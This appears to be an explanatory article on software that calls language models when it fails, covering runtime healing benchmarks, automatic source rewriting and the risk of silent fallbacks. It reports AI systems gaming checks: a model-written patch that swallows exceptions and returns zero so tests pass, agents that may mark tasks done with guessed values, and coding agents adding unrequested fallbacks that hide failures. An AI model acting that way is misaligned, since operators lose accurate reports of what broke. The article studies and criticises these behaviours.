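# Programs that call language models when they fail, and the risk of silent fallbacks

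## What a program can do when it fails, and where a language model comes in

Software can fail in ways its developers did not foresee, such as when a file is missing, a server does not reply, or an input arrives in an unfamiliar format. Programmers have traditionally written the response to such failures in advance or let the program stop. Since about 2023, some programs have instead responded to a failure by calling a large language model, a system trained on large amounts of text and code that can produce both. The model may repair the values the program was working with, rewrite the faulty code, supply the missing result itself, or choose what to do next. This can keep a service running through errors nobody planned for, but it can also replace a visible failure with a wrong result that looks normal, so that the system's operators never learn that anything broke.

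### One invoice, four responses

These ten lines of Python read the date from an invoice:

```python
from datetime import datetime

def invoice_date(text):
    for line in text.splitlines():
        if line.startswith("Date:"):
            value = line.removeprefix("Date:").strip()
            return datetime.strptime(value, "%Y-%m-%d").date()
    raise ValueError("invoice has no date line")

issued = invoice_date(invoice_text)
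```

The variable `invoice_text` holds the text of one invoice. The program reads the issue date from this text into `issued`, then adds thirty days to find when payment is due. The function that reads the date accepts only the year-month-day format, as in 2026-04-03. If an invoice has the line "Date: 03/04/2026", Python's date parser cannot match the date to this format and raises an exception, which signals that the program cannot complete a step. If nothing catches the exception, the program stops.

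Nothing catches the error here, so the program ends with a message that gives the offending text, the expected format and the line number. From this message, the operator (the person or team responsible for a system while it runs) can see fairly exactly why the program stopped.

The other three responses need a handler, a block of code that catches the exception and runs in place of the failed step:

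```python
try:
    issued = invoice_date(invoice_text)
except ValueError:
    issued = datetime.now().date()          # a default value
    # issued = invoice_date(invoice_text)   # or: a retry
    # issued = ask_model(invoice_text)      # or: a language model
```

With the default value, the program continues with today's date. Its program state, meaning the values it holds at a given moment in variables, objects and settings, now includes a date that isn't on the invoice. The default is a fallback, a second way of producing a result when the first fails. As written, it is also a silent failure, one whose signal never reaches a person in a form they can act on, because the handler discards the exception Python raised.

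The retry sends the same text through the same function and gets the same exception. A retry would have helped if the network connection had dropped while the program was fetching the invoice.

The language model reads the text and returns a date. If the letterhead shows an address in Milan, 3 April is the more likely reading, and the model will probably choose it. If there is no address, the model has to guess between 3 April and 4 March, and payment falls due on either 3 May or 3 April. Using the model is far more likely to give the right date than using today's date, but its mistakes are harder to spot. Anyone who scans the ledger will find it odd if a run of invoices are all dated the day they were processed, but a date with the day and month swapped looks normal.

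### Stopping or carrying on

Engineers were arguing over this choice decades before language models. *Why Do Computers Stop and What Can Be Done About It?* (Gray, 1985) separates two qualities that people often confuse. Availability is doing the right thing within the required time, and reliability is not doing the wrong thing. By these definitions, the invoice program that stops is reliable but unavailable. The one that fills in today's date appears to be available but is neither, because it does the wrong thing.

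Gray worked at Tandem, a maker of fault-tolerant computers, and proposed stopping only the module that failed. He wanted each module to be "fail-fast", meaning that it either works correctly or detects the fault, signals it and stops. A spare module then takes over within milliseconds, so the service continues.

*Fail Fast* (Shore, 2004) argues for failing fast in ordinary business software, using an example much like the invoice function. Shore's function reads a connection limit from a configuration file and returns 10 if the setting is missing. A developer mistypes the setting's name without noticing, and customers later run into slowdowns that take days to explain. If the function had raised an exception naming the setting and the file, the developer would have fixed the typo in thirty seconds. (These times are illustrative, not measured.) Shore also wants to keep customers from seeing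 crashes, so as a compromise he proposes one global handler that reports every unexpected exception and then moves on to the next item. The invoice program would alert an administrator, set the invoice aside and process the rest. This takes very little work to build, and any language-model fallback ought to improve on it.

The argument for stopping is strongest for systems that keep lasting records. A database specialist interviewed in ACM Queue compared stopping to the medical rule of doing no harm, saying that continuing without understanding what went wrong can be very dangerous.

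Carrying on after a failure can also go badly when the fallback contains no model. AWS's *Avoiding fallback in distributed systems* describes an outage of Amazon's retail site around 2001. A new feature showed shipping speeds beside each product, and every web server kept a cache of them to reduce load on the database. If the cache failed, the server queried the database directly, although the site could have kept running without the shipping speeds. This worked for months until all the caches failed at about the same time. The direct queries locked up the database, the whole site went down, and fulfilment centres worldwide stopped working.

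Amazon now almost never uses fallbacks, and AWS gives two reasons that are relevant to language models. The first is that fallback code seldom runs, so its bugs can stay hidden for months or years. The second is that a fallback better than the primary method should be used all the time, while a worse one shouldn't be introduced when things are already going wrong. In the invoice program, there is a reasonable case for keeping the model as a fallback even if it is better, since a parser is cheaper and faster for every invoice it can read, but there is no obvious safeguard against hidden bugs.

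### Older ways of recovering automatically

Researchers call software that recovers without human help "self-healing", and most of its methods predate language models by decades.

Retrying assumes that the failure will pass. Gray thought this was usually true of mature software, and he checked the error logs of one component, the spooler, on several dozen systems. Of 132 software faults, only one came back when a second process tried the operation again. But this was a single component of heavily tested software, and people had already found most of its persistent bugs. Gray called persistent faults Bohrbugs and those that vanish on a second look Heisenbugs. The invoice date failure is a Bohrbug. Retrying can also do damage, because overload is a common trigger for retries, which then add to the overload (Brooker, 2022, *Will circuit breakers solve my problems?*).

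Restarting discards the program's state and begins again from a clean one. This works only if there is a clean state to return to and the cause of the failure is gone by then. Rolling back discards less, because the program saves copies of its state, called checkpoints, and returns to the last good one. Database transactions give similar protection by undoing a group of changes unless all of them complete. Someone has to decide beforehand what to save and when, and Gray reported that this is difficult to program. After the rollback, the program usually runs the same code on the same input, so the invoice would cause the same exception again, though the other records would be intact.

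Hand-written handlers can do better, but only for errors that a programmer expected. Gray cites a study of an IBM mainframe operating system in which about 90% of software faults had a recovery routine written in advance, and the routines kept the system running 76% of the time.

*Enhancing Server Availability and Security Through Failure-Oblivious Computing* (Rinard, Cadar and colleagues, 2004) describes a much cruder approach. It presents a C compiler that lets programs keep running after invalid memory accesses, where a program reads or writes outside the memory set aside for a piece of data. The compiled program discards the value of an invalid write and receives an invented value for an invalid read. The invented values step through the small integers, with zero and one appearing most often. They vary because some loops end only when they read a particular value. Midnight Commander,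 a file manager, could search past the end of a buffer for a "/" character, and would hang if the invented values never included one.

The team tested five widely used programs with known memory errors: Midnight Commander, the mail readers Pine and Mutt, the Apache web server and the mail system Sendmail. The failure-oblivious versions of all five kept serving their users. When Mutt converted a mail folder's name to another encoding, it set aside space for twice the original length, but the conversion can lengthen a name by a factor of 7/3. The ordinary version overran the space and crashed. The failure-oblivious version cut the name short and requested a folder that did not exist from the mail server. The server returned an error that Mutt could already handle, and the user went on reading mail in other folders. Restarting would not have helped the ordinary version of Pine, because it failed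 while loading any mailbox that contained a particular kind of malformed message, and it would have encountered the same message on every start.

Rinard and colleagues attribute the method's success to short "error propagation distances", meaning that in a server, a mistake in one request has little effect on the next. They expected the method to suit numerical programs less well, because one error can spread through much of the computation. An invoice program resembles the numerical case, since a wrong date carries over into the ledger, the payment run and the tax return.

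They also openly acknowledged the drawbacks. Their compiler can log errors, but they wrote that "hiding errors is one of the primary goals of this research". They also warned of a bystander effect, in which developers who rely on a recovery mechanism take less care to remove errors from their own work. Both concerns apply at least as strongly to a mechanism that invents believable values.

### What a language model removes, and what it leaves

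Failure-oblivious computing needs no knowledge of the particular bug, but it does need a class of error fixed in advance and a rule for inventing values, which ignores what the program is for. The other methods work only if the failure goes away or a programmer anticipated it. In *Towards Agentic Runtime Healing*, Sun, Zhu and colleagues (2024) add several more strategies, such as modifying the input or reusing an existing handler, and say that all the methods share the weakness of following preset rules. The errors in their own tests recur on every run, so they argue, without measuring it, that retry and rollback would not recover from any of them. They did measure what happens when a program ignores its errors and continues, which gave the correct result in 4.3% of cases.

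With a language model, developers do not need to foresee a specific error, such as slashes in a date, because the model writes its response after the error occurs, with the error message, the code and the current values in its prompt. Developers still have to build the call to the model into the program and decide what data to send.

They still need a way to tell a right result from a wrong one. Monperrus (2018), in *Automatic Software Repair*, defines repair as turning unacceptable behaviour into acceptable behaviour *according to a specification*, and calls whatever judges the output an oracle. During development, a test suite can serve as the oracle. Once the invoice program is running, the only specification available is an implicit one that Monperrus also mentions, that the program must not crash. The program meets that specification whether it returns 3 April, 4 March or 1 January 1970.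 Bonilla, Diaz-de-Arcaya and colleagues (2026), in *AI-driven self-healing across the edge–cloud continuum*, found the same gap when they reviewed 99 studies of self-healing with AI. The literature often lacks the testing needed to ensure that an AI-generated repair does not introduce new bugs or security holes.

### Four places to call a model

Monperrus divides automatic repair into changing the state of a running program and changing its code. Language models can do either, and they add two options that the older division does not cover.

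| Where the model comes in | What goes in | What comes out | Does the change outlast the run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairing the state | Source code, error message, location of the error, program state | A short program that changes the state | No, apart from whatever the program saves afterwards |
| Rewriting the source | Source code, error message, sometimes tests | A changed source file | Yes, until someone reverses it |
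| Standing in for the code | The code or a description of its job, plus the input | A predicted result | No, apart from whatever the program saves afterwards |
| Choosing an agent's next step | The task, the steps so far, the tool's error message | The next action | The program stays the same, but the action's effects can last |

Repairing the state of a paused program so that it can continue, without changing its source code, is called runtime healing. The model writes a few lines of healing code, and the program runs them and continues, as in Sun and colleagues' system, Healer. *Trustworthy Runtime Error Healing in Real-World Repositories* (2026) extends the idea from short competition programs to larger code bases. For the invoice, the healing code could be a single line that assigns 3 April 2026 to `issued`. The bug remains in the source code, so the next invoice with slashes triggers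 another exception and another call, and the model may choose the other reading of the date.

Rewriting the source would add a second accepted format, such as day/month/year, to `invoice_date`. Later invoices with slashes would then be parsed consistently without a model, which is cheaper. But the same guess about date order would apply to all of them. An American invoice dated 03/25/2026 would still raise an exception, because there is no month 25, while one dated 03/04/2026 would always be read as 3 April instead of March 4, without an error. However, a developer can read, test and undo a change to the file.

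When a model stands in for the code, the program takes the model's answer as the result, as `ask_model` does above. In a stricter form, called model emulation, the language model predicts what a piece of code would do instead of running it. Chain of Code, a method from 2023, does this for lines that the Python interpreter cannot execute. No generated code runs, so a bad answer cannot delete a file by itself, but nothing makes the answer follow the rules in the code.

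An agent is a language model that works in a loop, calling tools and reading their results. If `invoice_date` is one of its tools and raises an exception, the model receives the exception as text, like any other tool result. The model might then call a different parser, look up the supplier's country, email the supplier, or enter a date and report the invoice as processed. The code may have no `except` line to mark where normal work ended and recovery began. If the agent schedules a payment for the wrong day, the payment stays scheduled after the run ends. Recovery from failed tool calls has become a research subject of its own, with work such as *PALADIN* (2025).

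## Repairing the state of a running program

Sun, Du and colleagues introduced Healer in *LLM as Runtime Error Handler* (2024), which they later revised and renamed *Towards Agentic Runtime Healing*. They describe Healer as the first system to use a language model for runtime healing.

### How Healer works

Healer runs Python programs and acts only on exceptions that no other handler has caught. One of the paper's examples is a program that finds the complement of a whole number by writing it in binary and swapping the ones and zeros. The number 5 is 101 in binary, so its complement is 010, or 2. The program collects the swapped digits in a string called `com`, and then turns the string back into a number:

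```python
complement = int(com[::-1][1:], 2)
```

If the input is 0, the loop that collects the digits never runs and `com` stays empty. Python cannot convert an empty string to a number, so this line raises an exception.

Healer intercepts the exception and pauses the program. It then builds a prompt from the source code, the error message, the location of the error and the program state, which here consists of `num` with the value 0 and `com` with nothing in it. The model replies with healing code:

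```python
com = '0'
complement = int(com[::-1], 2)
```

Healer runs these two lines on the paused state in a separate environment. If they finish without an error, the program takes the new values and continues at the line after the one that failed. The healing code must therefore correct the bad value and also do what the failed line was meant to do, which is why it assigns `complement`. In the team's tests, the model took less than four seconds to write the healing code, and Healer added less than a millisecond to the running time of programs that had no errors.

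Sun and colleagues count 0 as the correct answer in this example. But if zero is written as the single binary digit 0, swapping that digit gives 1. Neither the code nor the error message shows which convention the programmer wanted, so the model's answer is a guess, as it is with the ambiguous date on the invoice.

Another of their examples comes from SOS, an open-source tool that collects system logs and other debugging information. The program tries to create a directory that already exists, which raises an exception. Healing code could use the existing directory, delete and recreate it, or choose a different name. The program would continue in each case, but it might mix old files with new ones, lose the old files, or save the new ones where a later step does not look for them.

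Sun and colleagues note that developers will still need to reproduce and fix the bug, whatever the healing code does. In the complement program, the same bug also causes a crash on an input of 1.

Sun and colleagues argue for handling such bugs when the program crashes, rather than having the model fix them beforehand, because a crash reveals a bug's location, which somebody would otherwise have to find. They tried healing on programs that GPT-4 had already debugged, which still raised 109 runtime errors. With healing, 93 of the runs no longer raised an error and 43 gave the right answer.

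### The results from 2024

Sun and colleagues tested Healer on 1,185 cases, each a small program with an input that makes it crash. Some were buggy programs from existing collections, and others were answers that language models had written to coding exercises. With GPT-4, the strongest model tested but long since overtaken, 72.8% of the programs continued to the end (the proceed rate) and 39.6% passed their tests (the correct rate).

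The revised paper adds 47 cases from LiveCodeBench, a benchmark designed to avoid problems that models may have seen in training. This brings the total to 1,232 cases and GPT-4's figures to 73.0% and 38.7%, which are used below. Judging by the small change in the overall rates, GPT-4 got about 36 of the 47 new programs to continue, but only about 8 of them reached the right answer. The new problems may be harder, or GPT-4 may have remembered some of the older ones.

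GPT-4's correct rate was still far above the 4.3% for simply ignoring errors. But an operator also needs to know how far to trust a program that has continued after a repair. Every run that passes its test has also continued, so if *P* is the proceed rate and *C* the correct rate, the share of continued runs that are wrong is

*W* = 1 − *C* / *P*

About 47% of the programs that GPT-4 kept running ended with a wrong result (1 − 0.387 / 0.730).

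The proceed rate can be a poor guide to the correct rate. Of 42 programs that tried to use an attribute that an object did not have (an `AttributeError`), 37 continued and 14 were correct, so 62% of the continued runs were wrong. Of 312 programs that used a value of the wrong type (a `TypeError`), a smaller share continued (214), but 145 were correct, so only 32% of the continued runs were wrong. Continuing after a missing attribute seems easier than working out what it should have contained, although 42 cases are too few to be sure.

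Weaker models were wrong more often when their programs continued. On DebugBench, the collection that supplied 436 of the cases, *W* was 48% for GPT-4, 55% for GPT-3.5 and 63% for CodeQwen, a small open model. The team also trained the two weaker models further on examples of healing code and tested them on another collection. GPT-3.5's correct runs increased by 26.8% to 90, close to GPT-4's 96, but its continued runs increased by 31.7%, so *W* rose slightly. CodeQwen had 23.1% more continued runs and 65.8% more correct ones.

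### What the wrong repairs did

To study how healing code goes wrong, Sun and colleagues collected every piece of GPT-4's healing code on DebugBench that let a program continue to a wrong result. They found 204 pieces across 161 programs, so some programs must have been repaired more than once. The published code, *Healer*, has a setting that limits how many times it may call the model for one program.

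Two members of the team, each with more than three years of Python experience, compared each piece of healing code with the code that had failed. They listed 19 kinds of behaviour. The most common was importing a library (27.3%), followed by changing the value of a variable (21.0%) and giving a value to an undefined variable (10.2%). A few pieces left out part of the original logic (2.4%) or a return statement (2.9%). The team considered these omissions risky because they can send the program down an unexpected path.

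Three quarters of the wrong repairs followed patterns that an automatic check could detect. Sun and colleagues therefore suggest that Healer run only repairs whose behaviours are on a permitted list. This could prevent an omitted return statement, but it would do little about wrong values. Correct repairs also assign values to variables, so any useful list has to permit assignment, and the check cannot determine whether the value is right. The review covered only wrong repairs, so it cannot show whether any of the 19 behaviours is more common in them than in correct ones.

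### HealBench: errors from real projects

In September 2026, *Trustworthy Runtime Error Healing in Real-World Repositories* presented HealBench, a benchmark of 265 runtime errors from 18 open-source Python projects. The projects include the data library pandas, the numerical library numpy, the imaging library Pillow and the web crawler Scrapy. Before crashing, the programs run code from a median of 37 files and 130 functions.

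HealBench contains 265 cases drawn from three existing collections of real bugs, SWE-Bench, SWE-Bench Pro and R2E-Gym, which supply the developers' fix for each bug and tests to check it. Running the tests on the unfixed code produced 22,341 candidate errors. The researchers discarded 17,435 that did not fit the task, such as failed test assertions and problems with the test environment. They then dropped 450 errors that leave no process to continue, such as running out of memory, and 4,178 that were duplicates or unrelated to the bug. A manual review removed 13 more. In each remaining case, the test fails on the original code and passes on the fixed version.

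HealBench therefore covers just over 1% of the candidates, and its selection limits how far its results apply to software in production. The team excluded missing files, refused permissions, failed secure connections and missing libraries because these come from the environment rather than from a bug in the project, but running services often encounter them. Healer's earlier tests included missing files, and GPT-4 got programs past only half of those errors.

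The framework puts handlers around the statements of a project. When a handler catches an exception, the program pauses and the agent receives the error, the local variables and the source of the surrounding function. The agent can then read other files in the project, inspect live values by running short pieces of code, and submit healing code. It can also give up and re-raise the original exception. If the healing code fails, the agent receives the new error and can try again. Healing code works on the program's real objects, so any changes a failed attempt made to them remain, even if the agent then gives up.

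Access to other files can determine whether a repair succeeds. In the plotting library matplotlib, a function looked for a stored renderer, the object that draws a figure, on a subfigure that did not have one. Another file showed that the parent figure held the renderer, so the healing code was a single line, `fig = fig._parent`. The developers fixed the error by adding the missing property to the subfigure in the source code, which also prevents the error in later runs.

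### How often the repairs worked

The team tested Healer and three general coding agents (OpenAI's Codex and the open-source mini-SWE-agent and OpenHands), each with three models. Here the proceed rate is the share of cases in which the call under test ran to completion, and the correct rate is the share that passed the test. The fifth column gives *W*, calculated from these rates.

| Model | Method | Proceed rate | Correct rate | Continued runs that were wrong | Mean model cost per case |
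|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Terra | Codex | 38.11% | 28.68% | 25% | $0.34 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | mini-SWE-agent | 36.60% | 24.53% | 33% | $0.63 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | OpenHands | 29.81% | 21.51% | 28% | $0.25 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | Healer | 29.43% | 16.98% | 42% | $0.20 |
| GLM-5.2 | mini-SWE-agent | 32.83% | 25.28% | 23% | $2.50 |
| GLM-5.2 | Codex | 26.42% | 20.75% | 21% | $2.02 |
| GLM-5.2 | OpenHands | 15.47% | 12.08% | 22% | $1.17 |
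| GLM-5.2 | Healer | 7.92% | 4.91% | 38% | $0.74 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | mini-SWE-agent | 20.38% | 16.23% | 20% | $0.03 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Codex | 20.00% | 15.47% | 23% | $0.03 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Healer | 24.91% | 10.94% | 56% | $0.03 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | OpenHands | 9.43% | 8.30% | 12% | $0.01 |

Codex with GPT-5.6-Terra did best. Out of every 100 failures, about 29 led to a correct result, 9 led to a wrong one, and 62 still ended in failure. Healer with the same model had about 17 correct results and 12 wrong ones per 100 failures.

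Healer had the highest share of wrong runs with all three models, perhaps partly because it had no way to stop. Under the instructions, every method should re-raise the exception if it cannot find a safe and correct repair, but Healer's only tool submits healing code. It also cannot look at other files or inspect values before it answers. The experiment did not vary these abilities one at a time, so it cannot show how much each matters.

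A low share of wrong runs is not enough to recommend a system. OpenHands with DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the lowest share, 12%, but it got only 25 of the 265 programs to continue, and 22 of those passed. A system that attempts only the easiest repairs can look very reliable by this measure while leaving nearly every failure unrepaired.

A run also counts as right in *W* whenever it passes its test, but a test checks only some of what a program does. A repair can pass and still do harm, for example by deleting a file the test doesn't check. The true share of wrong runs is therefore probably higher than the share in the table.

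The best setting cost $0.34 per case, or about $1.19 per correct result when failed cases are included. Healer with the same model cost $1.18 per correct result. Codex with DeepSeek-V4-Flash cost about $0.20 per correct result but produced about half as many, and mini-SWE-agent with GLM-5.2 cost nearly $10. The team calculated the costs from list prices without checking them against bills, and some usage records were incomplete.

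### How far to trust the HealBench figures

Pass rates differed greatly between projects. Codex with GPT-5.6-Terra passed 80% of the Scrapy cases and 55% of the Pillow cases, but only 18% of the pandas cases and 11% of the numpy cases. Pandas and numpy supply 62% of the benchmark, so they largely determine the overall rate. Without them, the same setting passed 52 of 101 cases.

This fits Rinard and colleagues' view that errors spread further in numerical programs than in servers, but HealBench did not test that explanation, and its results are not entirely consistent with it. Mini-SWE-agent with GLM-5.2 passed 31% of the numpy cases, nearly three times as many as the setting that did best overall. GLM-5.2 also failed all 31 Pillow cases with all four methods, which looks more like a technical fault than a weakness of the model. Overall, 407 of the 3,180 runs ended in infrastructure errors,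 and the published rates include these as failures.

One bug can also cause a series of crashes. With GPT-5.6-Terra, the median number of recorded crashes per run ranged from 4 for Codex to 7 for mini-SWE-agent. Healer with DeepSeek-V4-Flash had a median of 18. Some of these crashes come from failed attempts at the same repair, but others are new errors that arise because the program is running on altered values. Each additional repair adds a chance of error. If a run needs four repairs and each has an independent 90% chance of being right, all four will be right only 66% of the time.

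The team ran each combination of method and model only once, so it didn't measure how much the results vary between runs. With 265 cases, sampling error alone gives a margin of about five percentage points on either side of Codex's 28.68%. Codex's four-point lead over mini-SWE-agent with the same model could easily disappear in a second experiment.

These results are not directly comparable with those from 2024. Healer's proceed rate was 73.0% with GPT-4 and 29.43% on HealBench with GPT-5.6-Terra, but the programs also changed from short exercises to large projects, the errors came from different sources, and a different team selected them by different rules. The drop is most likely due to harder cases, since GPT-5.6-Terra is a far stronger model than GPT-4. The share of continued runs that were wrong hardly changed, from 47% to 42%, but with so many differences this may be a coincidence.

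### Work that a repair can skip

On HealBench, as in Healer, the program does not run the failed statement again after a repair. It continues after the handler that caught the exception. If that handler surrounds a whole loop, the program can skip everything the loop had left to do. This is a simplified version of one of the benchmark's cases:

```python
for name, value in headers:
    environ["HTTP_" + name] = value
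```

The loop should copy each header of a web request into `environ`. But `headers` is a mapping, and looping over a mapping in Python gives only the names, so the first line raises an exception. Converting `headers` into a list of name and value pairs would correct the variable, but the program would then continue after the loop, and `environ` would contain none of the headers. The healing code avoided this problem by running the entire loop itself.

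That works if the loop fails at the start. But a program might be adding up 200 invoices when its loop fails on the 41st because that entry is malformed. If the healing code corrects only this entry, the total covers 40 or 41 invoices and the program reports it without an error. If the healing code runs the whole loop again without resetting the total, it counts the first 40 twice. The healing code has to determine which invoices the loop has already added and process the rest. The agents' instructions do state that execution continues after the handler and that the agents must restore every variable that later code needs.

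### When the exception should stay

Some exceptions should not be repaired. *Trustworthy Runtime Error Healing in Real-World Repositories* illustrates this with a function, `validate_whiskers`, which checks that its input is a pair of numbers but receives the single value '1.5'. A wrong repair converts this value to a number and returns it, so the program continues with an input that the function should have rejected. The right repair raises a `ValueError`. The example is illustrative and does not come from an agent's submission.

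The experiment produced failures of this general kind. In 19 of the 3,180 runs, the test failed because it expected an exception and none was raised. This is a small number, but the team had tried to exclude cases with expected exceptions from the benchmark.

An agent also gains little on HealBench by knowing when to stop. The tests all fail on the unrepaired code, so an agent that re-raises the first exception always scores zero for that case, the same as one that continues to a wrong result. With GPT-5.6-Terra, Codex re-raised exceptions more often than the other methods. That count also includes invalid replies and runs that had reached their limit on model calls, so it is not clear evidence of good judgement.

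A program can stop one task without shutting down entirely. The team gives the example of vLLM, a server for running language models. In versions before 0.12.0, a request containing a specially made one-pixel image could crash the server and end every other request it was handling. The team suggests that a model could recognise the problem from the program state and reject only the bad request. Its sender would still get an error, and the other requests would continue. The HealBench paper does not report a test of this, and a handler around each request, like the one Shore proposed, could do the same without a model.

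### Leaving the repair to a developer

A variant of runtime healing also pauses the failed program, but a person decides how to repair it. *DaiFu* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) applies this to deep learning jobs, which can run for days and lose hours of work in a crash. A developer usually adds two lines to the program, and DaiFu then intercepts exceptions and waits for instructions. The developer can use `pass` to retry the failed statement, `action` to run code that changes the program state, or `surgery` to replace the code of the running function. For example, if a graphics processor runs out of memory, the developer can use `action` to move the job's data to another processor and let the job continue.

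DaiFu can send a language model the program's code and a record of the crash. The model explains the likely cause and recommends fixes, but the developer chooses what to run.

DaiFu also addresses skipped work. Before the job starts, it splits the main function into smaller functions, one for the body of each loop. After a repair, it can resume at the failed statement in the middle of a loop and continue through the remaining iterations. This is important for training jobs, which consist mostly of loops. DaiFu recovered 31 of 32 test crashes with the splitting and 17 without it. Retrying alone recovered 3, all temporary errors that the team had simulated.

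The figure of 31 out of 32 is not comparable with the correct rates of Healer or HealBench, because He and colleagues derived the recovery steps from the known fix for each crash. The test shows that DaiFu can apply a correct repair, but it does not show whether a developer would find one. After a crash in the fine-tuning of a language model, DaiFu took 0.30 seconds on average to return the job to where it had been, compared with 10,018 seconds for a restart from the beginning. A script supplied the repair, so the 0.30 seconds include no time for a person to notice the crash and diagnose it. In the cases that had a measure of final results, such as accuracy, the team found no significant difference between recovered and restarted jobs.

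The one failure involved code that could not safely run twice. The known fix changed a line some way before the crash, so DaiFu had to repeat everything from that line onwards. Repeating the steps did not undo the changes the first run had made to the program state, just as repeating the invoice loop does not remove the first 40 amounts from the total. The same limit applies to any fault that deletes training data or clears the model before raising an exception. If another program kills the process, there is no paused state left to repair. He and colleagues therefore recommend using DaiFu together with checkpoints, not as a replacement for them.

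## Rewriting the source code after a failure

Unlike a repair to the program state, a change to the source code stays in place for later runs, whether it is right or wrong.

### From crash report to new version

When a program crashes, a supervising program sends a language model the error message, the chain of function calls that led to it, and the source code of the failing file or function. The model returns an edited version, and the supervisor runs it, ideally against a test suite. If a test fails, the supervisor sends the test's error message back to the model for another attempt. If every test passes, the supervisor either deploys the new version at once or asks a developer to approve it.

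The test suite needs a test that reproduces the crash and tests that would catch anything the rewrite breaks elsewhere. A crash in a running service rarely comes with a test that reproduces it, so a person or the model has to write one from the crash report. The report may contain the input, but it does not contain the correct result.

Bucaioni, Gualandi and Toma (2025), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Autonomous Run-time Error Repair*, gave ten models one attempt at rewriting each of 76 short C++ and Java programs that crashed. The programs were answers to exercises on LeetCode, a site for practising programming, and the site's hidden tests checked the new versions. On average, the models fixed 65.5% of the programs, with results ranging from 30.3% for Llama 3.2 to 94.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Newer models have since replaced all ten. The task was also easier than repair in production,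 because each prompt explained what the program was meant to do and a thorough test suite was available to check the answer.

### Three ways to apply a patch

Hackaday's *Wolverine gives your Python scripts the ability to self heal* (2023) describes one of the first tools of this kind. To demonstrate it, a developer known as BioBootloader misspelled a variable in a small calculator script and deleted the subtraction function. Wolverine ran the script, captured the error, sent it to GPT-4, wrote the suggested changes into the file and ran the script again. GPT-4 found both bugs, but its edit put a `return` statement where Python does not allow one. Wolverine sent the new error back to GPT-4, and the next version ran.

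Wolverine has no test suite, so it stops when the script no longer crashes. Each attempt runs the script from the beginning. This is harmless for a calculator, but a script that crashed after paying half its suppliers would pay them again. Wolverine changes the file without confirmation unless the user turns on an option to confirm each edit.

In *Self-Healing LiveViews*, Moriarity (2024) replaced faulty code without stopping the system. His experiment for the software consultancy DockYard uses Elixir, a language whose virtual machine can load a new version of a module while everything else keeps running. In the example, a web page has buttons that change the colour of a dot. The function that looks up the colour has no entry for indigo, so clicking the indigo button crashes the page's process. As the process ends, it passes the exception to GPT-4, which identifies the file, line and function.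 The program extracts that function from the source file and sends it to GPT-4 with the exception. It then inserts the corrected function into the module's source code and compiles the module into the running system. The first click on indigo still fails, but a later one works.

The repair process has no tests and no approval step, and Moriarity advises against using any of this in production. His published code also never writes the corrected text back to the file, so the running program differs from the source a developer would read. If another function in the same module crashed later, the second repair would start from the old file and undo the first.

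*Dynamic Mitigation of RESTful Service Failures Using LLMs* (Salva and Sue, 2025) describes a method that leaves the existing code unchanged. For web services that receive requests over HTTP, it defines 18 "healing operators", each for one kind of security weakness. Tests for these weaknesses run regularly, and a server error can also trigger them. When a test fails, the model writes a wrapper around the faulty service. The wrapper can be a separate service that filters incoming and outgoing messages, or a set of new classes that the developers' project loads alongside its own. If the wrapper does not pass enough tests, the operator uses a simpler fallback, usually returning to an older, trusted version.

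| Design | What the repair changes | How long it lasts | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolverine | The script's source file | For all later runs | Restore an earlier copy of the file |
| Self-healing LiveView | The module in the running system, but not its source file | Until the system restarts or another repair replaces the module | Restart the system |
| Healing operators, separate service | The route that requests take to the old service | As long as the new service is in place | Send requests directly to the old service |
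| Healing operators, added classes | The classes that the project loads | For all later runs of that version | Remove the added classes and redeploy |

Undoing a patch does not reverse what the program did while the patch was active. Payments it sent and records it changed have to be corrected separately.

Salva and Sue tested four of the 18 operators on 15 services, using two open models. They planted weaknesses in the services and kept 200 faulty versions that failed at least one security test. The model wrote three candidate repairs for each fault, and a manual check found that 85% of the top-ranked candidates had removed the weakness. Some repairs also broke the service, and with two of the operators the share of functional tests that passed sometimes fell as low as 20%. The acceptance rule would reject those repairs, but it only requires scores above 90%, so a repair that breaks one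 functional test in twenty can still go live.

The models also rated their own repairs, usually between 80 and 100 out of 100. These ratings were almost uncorrelated with the test results (−0.17 to 0.07), so they cannot replace the tests.

When Salva and Sue applied all four operators to the same method in turn, the added wrapper classes also began to interfere with one another, and the share of versions that passed more than 90% of their tests dropped by up to 30%. Separate services avoided this problem, but each repair added another service to run.

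### How a patch can hide the fault

A patch can stop a crash without correcting anything. This function reads the total from an invoice:

```python
from decimal import Decimal

def amount_due(text):
    for line in text.splitlines():
        if line.startswith("Total:"):
            return Decimal(line.removeprefix("Total:").strip())
    raise ValueError("invoice has no total line")
```

A German supplier writes "Total: 1.250,00", meaning one thousand two hundred and fifty. Python cannot read this as a number and raises an exception. A model that receives the crash report might return this version:

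```python
def amount_due(text):
    try:
        for line in text.splitlines():
            if line.startswith("Total:"):
                return Decimal(line.removeprefix("Total:").strip())
        raise ValueError("invoice has no total line")
    except Exception:
        return Decimal("0")
```

Suppose the project has one old test, and somebody adds another based on the crash report:

```python
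def test_ordinary_total():
    assert amount_due("Total: 1250.00") == Decimal("1250.00")

def test_german_total_does_not_crash():
    assert amount_due("Total: 1.250,00") is not None
```

The first test passes because an ordinary invoice never reaches the `except` block. The second test failed before the patch and passes now because the patched code returns zero, which the test accepts as a value. The patch meets the usual standard for a repair because it fixes the failing test and breaks no other, even though the ledger now shows that the supplier is owed nothing.

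The patch also catches the exception that the original author raised on purpose. An invoice with no total line used to stop the program, and now it counts as zero too. A test that checked for this `ValueError` would have failed on the patched code. A test that compared the German total with 1250.00 would also have failed, but its author would need to know what amount the supplier meant.

Other patches return an empty list or placeholder data. If a function that downloads new invoices returns an empty list whenever the connection fails, the rest of the program cannot distinguish a broken connection from a day without invoices. A patch can also hide an error without an `except` block. A reader of Hackaday's article suggested the example of a function that accepts an angle of up to π radians but receives a value in degrees. A patch could reduce every larger value to π, which would remove the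 error but leave the wrong unit in place.

### Fallbacks that nobody asked for

Coding assistants also write such fallbacks into new programs, before anything has failed. In *AI coding agents rely too much on fallbacks*, the programmer Sean Goedecke describes this behavior in Claude Code, Codex and Copilot. He asked Codex to group a wiki's pages by topic, for which he would use an established clustering method called Louvain. An agent given this kind of task usually adds a simpler method in case the first fails, such as grouping the pages alphabetically. A programmer who isn't careful may then believe he is testing Louvain when the program has grouped the pages alphabetically.

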